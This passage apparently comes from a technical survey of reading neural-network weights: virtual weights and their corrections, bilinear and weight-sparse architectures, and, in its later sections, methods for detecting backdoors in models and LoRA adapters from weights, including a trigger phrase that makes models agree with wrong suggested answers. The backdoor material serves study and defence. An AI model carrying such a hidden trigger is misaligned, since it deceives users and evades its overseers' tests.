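The model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million virtual weights. This expansion makes each connection visible separately but adds no information about the original model, because the same small matrices still determine all the virtual weights.

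One of these connections, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output token, points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. When the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", it correctly predicts "E", even though none of its three main paths ranks "E" first. The top token is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

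### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find out which connections matter, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. If $a$ lists the changes that the weight makes to the logits and $p$ lists the model's probabilities for the next token, then

$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

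where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over text and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance across tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it simplifies to

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

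A weight is therefore effective only if its source is active when its target is a plausible next token. Suppose two sources are each active, with $s = 1$, on one token in a thousand. If the first source has a weight of 3 to a token with probability one in a million, that weight has an effectiveness of $4.5 \times 10^{-9}$. If the second has a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2, that weight has an effectiveness of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, about 18,000 times as much.

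Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is missing. For a weight to a logit, with $t$ as the correct next token, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big].$$

The last term counts only when $j$ is the correct token. For "IN" and "utions", this never happens in the training data. The logarithm is negative for any positive weight, so the helpfulness is also negative, regardless of the other paths. But the harm is small because the other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. The most effective weights from "IN" are about a thousand times as effective as this one. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second.

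Both measurements take a lot of data. Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of every weight on about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness is easy to compute for weights that lead to logits but takes a lot of compute for the rest, so they estimated it for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens. They needed that many because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

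### Most of the expanded model is dispensable, but much of it helps

Helpful and harmful weights turned up at every size, but effectiveness separated them better than size did. In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense because training puts strong pressure on a harmful weight that often changes the output, and little on one that rarely does.

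Ranking weights by effectiveness still doesn't remove all interference. One feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script. The ranking moves those weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the fairly effective ones.

Turner and colleagues also removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. On held-out text, removing 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats per token, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. (A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural.) The full model's loss was 3.38 nats, against 8.32 for guessing tokens at random. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage. But after losing 85% of its virtual weights, the model still had about 50 million, about 17 times its original number of parameters. When they kept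 only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, its predictions became much worse.

A better ranking probably wouldn't narrow the weights down to a number a person could read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which corresponds to more than 150 million in the whole model. That figure probably exaggerates the amount of structure, because many of these weights may help slightly by accident. Another 12.7% of the sample had no effect, and only about 55% of the rest were helpful, which is not far from an even split.

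The total help is more concentrated. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights, about 8 million, provide 90% of it, and that 13.6% provide 99%. These estimates come from adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

They suspect that the main obstacle is the choice of units, since the same model can have many connections when described in one set of units and few in another. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and 1,000 others begin them. Expressing the rule that a beginning can follow an ending takes a million weights between tokens, but only one between a feature for endings and a feature for beginnings. No method of filtering the million weights would reveal the simpler description.

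### Cheaper corrections from co-activation

Measuring each weight's effect on the loss is impractical for large models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a correction that takes less compute, and applies it to an 18-layer model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight between two features is the inner product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between.

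Their first correction, expected residual attribution (ERA), multiplies the virtual weight by the average activation of the source, counting only tokens on which the target also fires. The second, target-weighted ERA (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens on which the target fires strongly:

$$\mathrm{ERA}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

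Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the two features. For one feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to unrelated features. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these and kept the sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

Ameisen and colleagues also examined all the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that never fired together in this sample. They think this suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because a larger sample might contain inputs on which those connections are active.

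An invented example shows how ERA works and where it goes wrong:

| Connection | Virtual weight | Tokens on which both fire | Source activation on those tokens | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features | 4 | none | – | 0 |
| Useful connection | 0.5 | 1% | 2 | 0.01 |
| Tiny weight between common features | 0.01 | 50% | 2 | 0.01 |
| One feature that always silences another | −5 | none | – | 0 |

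The correction rightly removes the first connection, but it ranks the third as high as the second. In practice, Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA scores. The correction fails more seriously in the fourth row, where one feature reliably prevents another from firing. The two never fire together, so the correction deletes the connection even though it is effective. Turner and colleagues partly avoid this problem by recomputing the target feature without the weight, which shows whether the feature would have fired.

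Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested a similar correction on three vision transformers. They multiplied each virtual weight by how often the two features fired together, then disabled the ten highest-ranked features for each of 50 kinds of object and measured classification accuracy:

| Features disabled | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
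| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by virtual weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by the product of the two | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Disabling the features chosen by the product did the most damage in every model, so the weights and co-activation each contain information that the other lacks. Disabling random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, which suggests that small differences in the table mean little. For DINO, the product did only 0.05 more damage than the virtual weights alone.

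Corrections can also go wrong by treating connections one at a time. Suppose two features always fire together and send $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ to an output that should be zero. Removing only the negative weight causes an error, so it counts as helpful, but removing both changes nothing. Arora and colleagues account for such combinations by learning a ranking of all the weights, so that the network performs well however many of the top-ranked weights it keeps. In their version of the toy model, this found the real connections much more reliably than virtual weights, ERA, TWERA or co-activation did. Removing the lowest-ranked weights even lowered the network's loss, as one would expect if they were interference. The method needs training data and has not yet been applied to the virtual weights of a full language model.

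All these corrections are computed from a dataset, so they also miss connections that matter only on inputs absent from it. Olah and colleagues note that interference weights may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think analysts can probably ignore interference when studying a model's alignment, but they aren't fully convinced.

### When are the raw weights informative?

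Sometimes no correction is necessary. In Turner and colleagues' model, one feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters, and its most negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script, such as "European". Ranking by effectiveness barely changes the list, probably because the feature promotes a large group of related tokens that are all plausible whenever it fires. The French feature shows that not every feature tied to a language behaves this way.

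Raw weights are also easier to read when the analyst compares only features that are active in the same narrow setting. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 addition problems, from 0+0 to 99+99, and kept the features that fired on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense without further correction. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 fed into features for answers that end in 5. Choosing the features took data, but far less than the hundreds of millions of tokens used for the other corrections. The restriction works because it removes most pairs of features that are never active together. Large interference weights do the least harm between such features, so they can survive training.

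A third condition is that the analyst adds up every path between the same two points. One feature in Turner and colleagues' model fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant input. An analyst who looked only at the largest positive weights would have wrongly concluded that the feature tracks position. The direct weight from the line-break token is small, and other whitespace tokens have the most negative weights. Attention detects that the text is code, and the negative weights stop the feature from firing on ordinary spaces.

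## Can networks be built so that their weights are easier to read?

Virtual weights are easy to compute because they pass only through matrix multiplications. Once a path runs through an MLP, the weights no longer give one number for each connection, because the input determines which neurons are on. Two ReLU neurons are enough to show this:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

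| Input | Neurons that are on | Formula near this input | Effect of raising $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | both | $2x_2$ | none |
| (1, 3) | first | $x_1 + x_2$ | raises $y$ |
| (−1, −3) | second | $x_2 - x_1$ | lowers $y$ |

The $n$ neurons in a layer can be on or off in up to $2^n$ patterns, each with its own matrix. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the MLP with an approximation learned from data. Instead, researchers can train a network that doesn't have the problem by removing either the nonlinearity or most of the weights.

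### Layers that multiply instead of switching

Many current language models use gated MLPs, which compute $P\,[(Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)]$, where $W$, $V$ and $P$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies these MLPs without $\sigma$. In the resulting bilinear layer, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input.

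To see what the layer writes along an output direction $u$, let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be the rows of $W$ and $V$ for neuron $a$, and let $c = P^\top u$. The output along $u$ is

$$\sum_a c_a\,(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top M x, \qquad M = \sum_a c_a\, w_a v_a^\top.$$

Since $x^\top M x = x^\top M^\top x$, replacing $M$ with the symmetric matrix $Q = \tfrac12(M + M^\top)$ changes nothing. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$, so

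$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2.$$

Because this formula holds for every input, an analyst can rank the input directions by how strongly they raise or lower the output, without running the network.

Take a single neuron that multiplies two inputs, so that $y = x_1x_2$. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue $\tfrac12$ for $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $-\tfrac12$ for $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$.

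| Input | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either input alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel. Both inputs together activate only the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. A pair of equal and opposite eigenvalues is a sign that the layer detects when two inputs are present together.

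### Reading an image classifier and fooling it

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers with one bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. For each digit, they took the classifier's output vector as $u$ and displayed the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, and the top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

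Training affects how readable the eigenvectors are. The eigenvectors of classifiers trained without added noise concentrated on stray pixels, a sign of overfitting that is visible in the weights.

The researchers also used the eigenvectors to build masks, fixed patterns that make the classifier misclassify other digits as a chosen one. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one directly to an image could activate several. They therefore computed a pattern for each of ten leading eigenvectors, so that its inner product is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. This required no training and no runs of the classifier. Masks for the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than the same pixels in shuffled order, and they shifted the errors towards 3.

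A mask worked on a classifier trained without noise even when it covered only the outer edge of the image, where fewer than 1% of images have any ink. Ordinary test images would rarely expose this weakness, but the eigenvectors show it directly.

Pearce and colleagues also tried a public challenge to find the hidden rule a digit classifier had learned. The rule was to answer "true" for images that resemble a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier solvers needed the dataset and a hint. In a bilinear classifier trained on the same task, one eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was enough to perform the task. This doesn't quite solve the original challenge, because the method doesn't work on the original network.

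### How "not" turns "bad" into "good"

In a deeper network, the useful output directions are unknown, so Pearce and colleagues took them from SAEs. If the input to a bilinear layer is a sum of decoder vectors $d_j$ with strengths $z_j$, then an output feature with encoder vector $e$ receives

$$\sum_{j,k} z_j z_k\; d_j^\top Q\, d_k,$$

where $Q$ is the matrix for $u = e$. Each number $d_j^\top Q d_k$ works like a virtual weight for a pair of features.

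In a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, one output feature in layer 4 promotes words such as "good" and "safe". The pairs of features that affect it most combine a feature for negation words, such as "not", with one that promotes words such as "bad". Neither feature has much effect alone, but together they switch the prediction from negative words to positive ones.

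The matrix for this feature has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ of the multiplying neuron. An estimate from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit because it was clear, so this example doesn't show how many other circuits are this simple.

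A broader test covered this model and two larger ones, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. With one eigenvector per feature, the average correlation was about 0.65, and with two, most features were above 0.75. These correlations are good for such a short description, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance. They also cover only inputs on which the feature fires, so they don't show whether the estimate correctly predicts when a feature stays off.

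The results also depend on how long the SAE is trained. In a separate experiment with dictionaries four times as large, training the SAE 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. An undertrained SAE could therefore lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that a layer's computation is complicated.

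The bilinear architecture itself raises the loss only slightly, at least in small models. On the children's stories, a bilinear transformer reached a loss of 1.337, and one with SwiGLU, a common gated design, reached 1.321. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the same loss. With equal training time instead of equal data, the losses were almost equal (1.337 against 1.336) because the bilinear layers run faster.

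### Dictionaries with quadratic features

Quadratic formulas can also describe features in a model that has no bilinear layers. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) replaced the SAE's ReLU features with quadratic ones, $z_i = x^\top W_i x$, where $x$ is now an activation vector of the model under study. The sum of two such features is $x^\top (W_1 + W_2)\,x$, so an analyst can combine features by adding their matrices. The eigenvalues show the shape of the region where a feature has a given value:

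| Feature | Eigenvalues | Points in the plane where it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2$ | 1, 0 | two parallel lines |
| $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ | 1, 1 | a circle |
| $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ | 1, −1 | a hyperbola |

One feature can therefore cover the whole plane of a circle, such as the weekday circle that clustering found, whereas an ordinary SAE needs at least two features. However, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is the same everywhere on the circle, so it identifies the plane but can't show whether the days form a continuous ring or seven separate points. Quadratic features also have the same value for $x$ and $-x$, so they can't distinguish two concepts that a model stores as opposite directions.

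Like SAEs, these autoencoders are trained on activations, but they reconstruct the products of all pairs of coordinates, $xx^\top$, rather than $x$ itself. Dooms and Gauderis trained one on a layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and extracted three-dimensional subspaces from the autoencoder's weights alone. When they projected activations onto these subspaces, the first digits of years formed a circle, and different senses of "new" formed a triangle. These examples were among the most interesting of about 50 candidates they inspected, and they judged that roughly half of the candidates had some curved or clustered structure.

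*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the autoencoder on Qwen 3.5. Atomic features each square a single direction. Composite features combine a few squared directions, on average about 16 from a shared set of 16,384. Quadratic features have no such limit. The quadratic version reconstructed activations best and the atomic version worst at every layer tested, and models from the Gemma and Llama families gave similar results. This order partly follows from the design, since each version can represent everything that the more restricted ones can. Most composite features needed five dimensions or fewer. One composite feature grouped mentions of the United States, with a small cluster for each token in "U.S.", and another placed "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

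Comparing these errors with an ordinary SAE's requires a correction, because an SAE that reconstructs a vector of length one with a small squared error $s$ has an error of about $2s$ on the products. After this correction, the bilinear autoencoders did better in most layers. But the comparison gives them an advantage, because the SAE could use only 32 features at a time, whereas quadratic features have no cutoff and can all contribute a little.

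Dooms and colleagues also compared dictionaries from autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. Individual features agreed by 15 to 50%, but the subspaces they covered agreed by over 90% when the sparsity was similar. Dooms and Gauderis had found over 99% agreement of this global kind between random seeds. They computed it from the weights using the frame operator $\sum_i \mathrm{vec}(W_i)\,\mathrm{vec}(W_i)^\top$, where $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens a matrix into a vector. Different sets of features can have the same frame operator.

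The training objective helps explain the agreement. Without a sparsity penalty or limits on the features' shape, it is the same as that of principal component analysis, which has a single best subspace but no preferred set of directions within it. The result still supports comparing whole subspaces instead of individual features. Neither study tested whether changing these features changes the model's behaviour.

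### Transformers with mostly zero weights

A different approach keeps the nonlinearity but gives each neuron so few connections that a person can follow them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so far fewer could be interference weights.

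The researchers devised 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components (a circuit) that could still perform it with all the others frozen at their average values. The circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

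Gao and colleagues also considered whether someone could have found each circuit from the weights, without examples of the task. They counted every connection that the circuit's main components have to the rest of the network:

| Task | Connections of the main components | Could the weights alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41 | probably |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | perhaps not |
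| Counting nested brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for minor components | unlikely |

The researchers needed task data to find the bracket circuit, but they could still use it to predict failures on inputs outside that data. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both kinds of input caused errors in the full sparse model, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

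Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but questioned whether these circuits show what the model does. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit search found a circuit of about 30 components that was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to learn this task. The sensible version of the task, where the correct words were "he" and "she", needed about 10 components.

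In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one male and one female name, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also worked. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori had set the removed components to zero instead of their averages, which gives smaller and perhaps less faithful circuits. These failures come from the search, so they weaken the evidence from small circuits but don't show that the sparse weights are misleading.

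### Can single weights be explained?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested non-zero MLP weights one at a time, without choosing a task. They set each weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and noted where its predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

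To check a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text. In the strictest test, a weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
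|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training helps, but most non-zero weights still failed the test. The test may underestimate how many weights have an explanation, since the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not meaning. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

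The test depends on data throughout, so it doesn't show that anyone could work out these rules from the weights alone. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. All the new samples came from the same kind of text as the original.

### What carries over to existing models?

Most deployed language models have gated MLPs with a nonlinearity, which have no exact quadratic description. An experiment by Pearce and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning can make these MLPs bilinear, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) concludes that getting a bilinear MLP requires training from scratch. SwiGLU's nonlinearity is $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$, which becomes the linear function $z/2$ when $\beta$ is zero. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered $\beta$ to zero while fine-tuning TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 400 million tokens, compared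 with 3 trillion in its original training. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than after the same fine-tuning with $\beta$ unchanged.

Conversion therefore looks affordable, but it produces a different model. A similar average loss doesn't guarantee that the two behave alike on rare inputs.

Depth is another obstacle. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers that also replace the softmax in attention with multiplication, and reports that they perform about as well as standard ones on language tasks. But the formula quickly gets more complicated with each layer. Two bilinear MLPs in a row give products of up to four inputs, and twelve give products of up to 4,096. The eigenvectors describe one layer at a time, so following a computation through the whole network still requires tracing features from layer to layer.

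Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models to match the best models. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. In a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

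To save computation, Gao and colleagues propose training the sparse copy only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception. The copy would then learn to match the dense model only on the chosen inputs.

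## Has reading weights revealed behaviour that testing would miss?

A sparse copy that learns to match a model only on chosen inputs has the same weakness as ordinary testing, because neither covers an input that nobody chose. The case for auditing a model through its weights starts from this weakness and has three steps:

1. Tests only sample the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion phrases of four tokens, so nobody can try them all.
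2. The weights determine what the model does on every input, including the phrases that nobody tried.
3. Examining the weights may therefore reveal behaviour that no test has triggered.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third doesn't necessarily follow. Weights can determine a fact without making it easy to find, just as a large number determines its prime factors even when they are hard to compute. Whether auditors can find hidden behaviour by reading weights is therefore partly an empirical question. Most of the evidence concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

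### How a rare behaviour drops out of the analysis

One objection is that an SAE may have no feature for the behaviour. Suppose an SAE leaves out a feature that fires with strength $a$ on a fraction $p$ of its training inputs. If the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, the omission adds $pa^2$ to the average squared error. That is 0.04 for a feature that fires with strength 2 on 1% of inputs, but only 0.00001 for one that fires with strength 10 on one input in ten million. If the behaviour's trigger never appears in the training data, the omission adds nothing to this error. Any analysis based on an SAE that omits the feature will also miss it.

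Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) make this objection in *Watch the Weights* and cite a benchmark on detecting concepts. An SAE's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.702 when half of the examples contained the concept and 0.239 when only 1% did. The argument from the training objective is stronger than this benchmark, which is weak support because F1 falls as positive examples become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. For example, a detector that catches 70% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives scores 0.70 in the first case and below 0.05 in the second.

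The other objection is that the filters that make virtual weights readable, such as Turner and colleagues' ranking by effectiveness, would remove a rarely triggered backdoor's connection along with the interference weights. Suppose the trigger appears once in their 537 million tokens, and a weight of 3 connects its feature to a token with probability 0.2. The effectiveness of that weight is about $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$. A weight of 1 to the same token from a feature that fires on one token in a thousand is about 60,000 times as effective.

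Both problems come from relying on a corpus. An analyst can avoid them by starting from the vocabulary, because the embedding matrix has a vector for every token, however rare. Another option is to start from the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, which includes whatever the fine-tuning changed.

### Tokens that training neglected

A model's vocabulary can include tokens that the model hardly ever saw in training, because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is usually trained separately on its own data. These glitch tokens can make the model hallucinate or produce garbled text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) introduced automated ways to find them from the embedding weights and the tokenizer's configuration. The weights help because, if a token never appears in the training data, training is unlikely to shape its vector the way it shapes the others.

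*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space. Its tool, GlitchHunter, links the token vectors in a graph, picks out suspicious clusters and then queries the model to check them. Across eight models, GlitchHunter needed 73% fewer queries than testing every token. At best, 99% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens, but on average it found only 63% of the glitch tokens in a model.

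Ordinary test prompts would rarely contain a glitch token, so these searches support the argument for reading weights. However, a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens is small enough to test one token at a time, so reading the weights mainly saves work. Running the model can also be the better choice. *GlitchProber* (2024) classifies tokens by the attention patterns and MLP activations they produce, and reports higher accuracy than earlier methods in 40% less time.

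### Can a classifier recognise a poisoned model?

Backdoors are harder to find because the trigger can be any phrase or even a topic. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, asked research teams to decide which of many trained models contained a backdoor. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters. Trigger inversion runs the model and adjusts an input until the input sets off the bad behaviour.

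One weight test applies to classifiers whose last layer takes ReLU outputs as input. If a trigger forces every input into one class, that class's row of weights in the last layer tends to contain unusually large positive values. An analyst can sum each row, then divide the gap between the two largest sums by the range of all the sums. For sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, this ratio is 0.33. For 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.0, it is 0.8, which suggests the last class may be the target.

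*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses a more general method that needs no theory of what a backdoor looks like. Its basic form subtracts a reference model's weights, selects the individual weights that best separate clean from poisoned models, and fits a linear classifier. Reese and colleagues report an AUC (the probability that a random poisoned model scores higher than a random clean one) between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds of the competition. In a sixth round, on object detection, the AUC was 0.52, which is close to guessing, while the best other method reached 0.93.

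The arbitrary numbering of neurons also affected the AUC. For models trained from different random starting points, sorting the values in each weight matrix removed the numbering and raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of image classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. But sorting also discards each weight's position, which is useful when all the models started from the same pretrained network. In one such set, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

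Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, but is much less effective on large, complex architectures. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. It also produces a candidate trigger that an auditor can test, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability. They consider the whole problem unsolved for large language models.

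### Small add-ons and larger models

More recent work looks for backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small weight updates that adapt a language model to a task and that people share online. An adapter is itself a weight difference, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, so the update can act along only a few directions. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a simple rule such as "if the trigger appears, give this reply" to concentrate the update in even fewer directions.

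They measured this with the update's singular values. Two of their statistics are the largest value's share of the total and the entropy of all the shares:

| Singular values (invented) | Largest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.4 | 1.09 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The other three are the largest singular value itself, the overall size of the update, and the kurtosis of its entries. Computing all five for each of four attention matrices in one layer gives 20 numbers per adapter. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The classifier correctly classified all 100 new adapters for each model.

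The new adapters used the same two triggers as the training set, so this result doesn't show that the classifier would recognise an unfamiliar backdoor. The classifier raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but that is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. At 6%, it would wrongly flag 6,000 of every 100,000 clean adapters.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compared a weight statistic with a behavioural test on the same adapters. The statistic measured how much the size of an adapter's update varied across matrices. The behavioural test put various phrases before a prompt and checked how the answers changed. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the weight statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. The behavioural test did too when its phrases resembled the trigger. When they didn't, it caught only 83 to 87%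 of the poisoned adapters at a threshold with no false alarms, and the weight statistic caught all the ones it missed.

This is a direct example of weights revealing what a test had missed, but it didn't carry over to a model with 7 billion parameters. The weight statistic's AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic did better than 0.70, because the random seed affected the weights more than the poisoning did. The behavioural test still worked at its original threshold. Lelle had only four clean adapters for the larger model, so 0.65 is a rough estimate. For a third model, from the Llama family, the original statistic scored 0.56 while several others scored 1.00, so an auditor without labelled examples wouldn't know which statistic to trust.

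### A detector that has never seen a backdoor

*Weight Oracles* detects backdoors without training on backdoored networks. It trains a language model to answer questions about the weights of tiny transformers, such as whether they contain dead neurons, using examples of ten kinds of harmless defect. It then computes an anomaly score for each new network from the model's answers to 13 such questions. This score detected one standard kind of backdoor with an AUC of 0.93, and a mixture of four kinds with an AUC of 0.81. A hand-written statistic did slightly better on the kind of backdoor it suited (0.927 against 0.889) but fell below 0.5 on another, while the language model stayed between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four.

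At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the detector also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would have one. The networks were also very small, with about 2,000 parameters each.

An earlier version of the language model had learned to simulate the networks with 99% accuracy, with ordinary code chaining the steps together. Starting the detector from this simulator lowered its AUC on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73. This suggests that the detector mostly recognises unusual weight statistics rather than what the networks compute. *Weight Oracles* describes these statistics as correlates of a backdoor, not its mechanism.

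### Reading the trigger from a weight difference

After a classifier flags a model, the auditor still has to find the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to read part of the trigger from the weights. The models in this study answered questions about capital cities, but when a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, they agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested.

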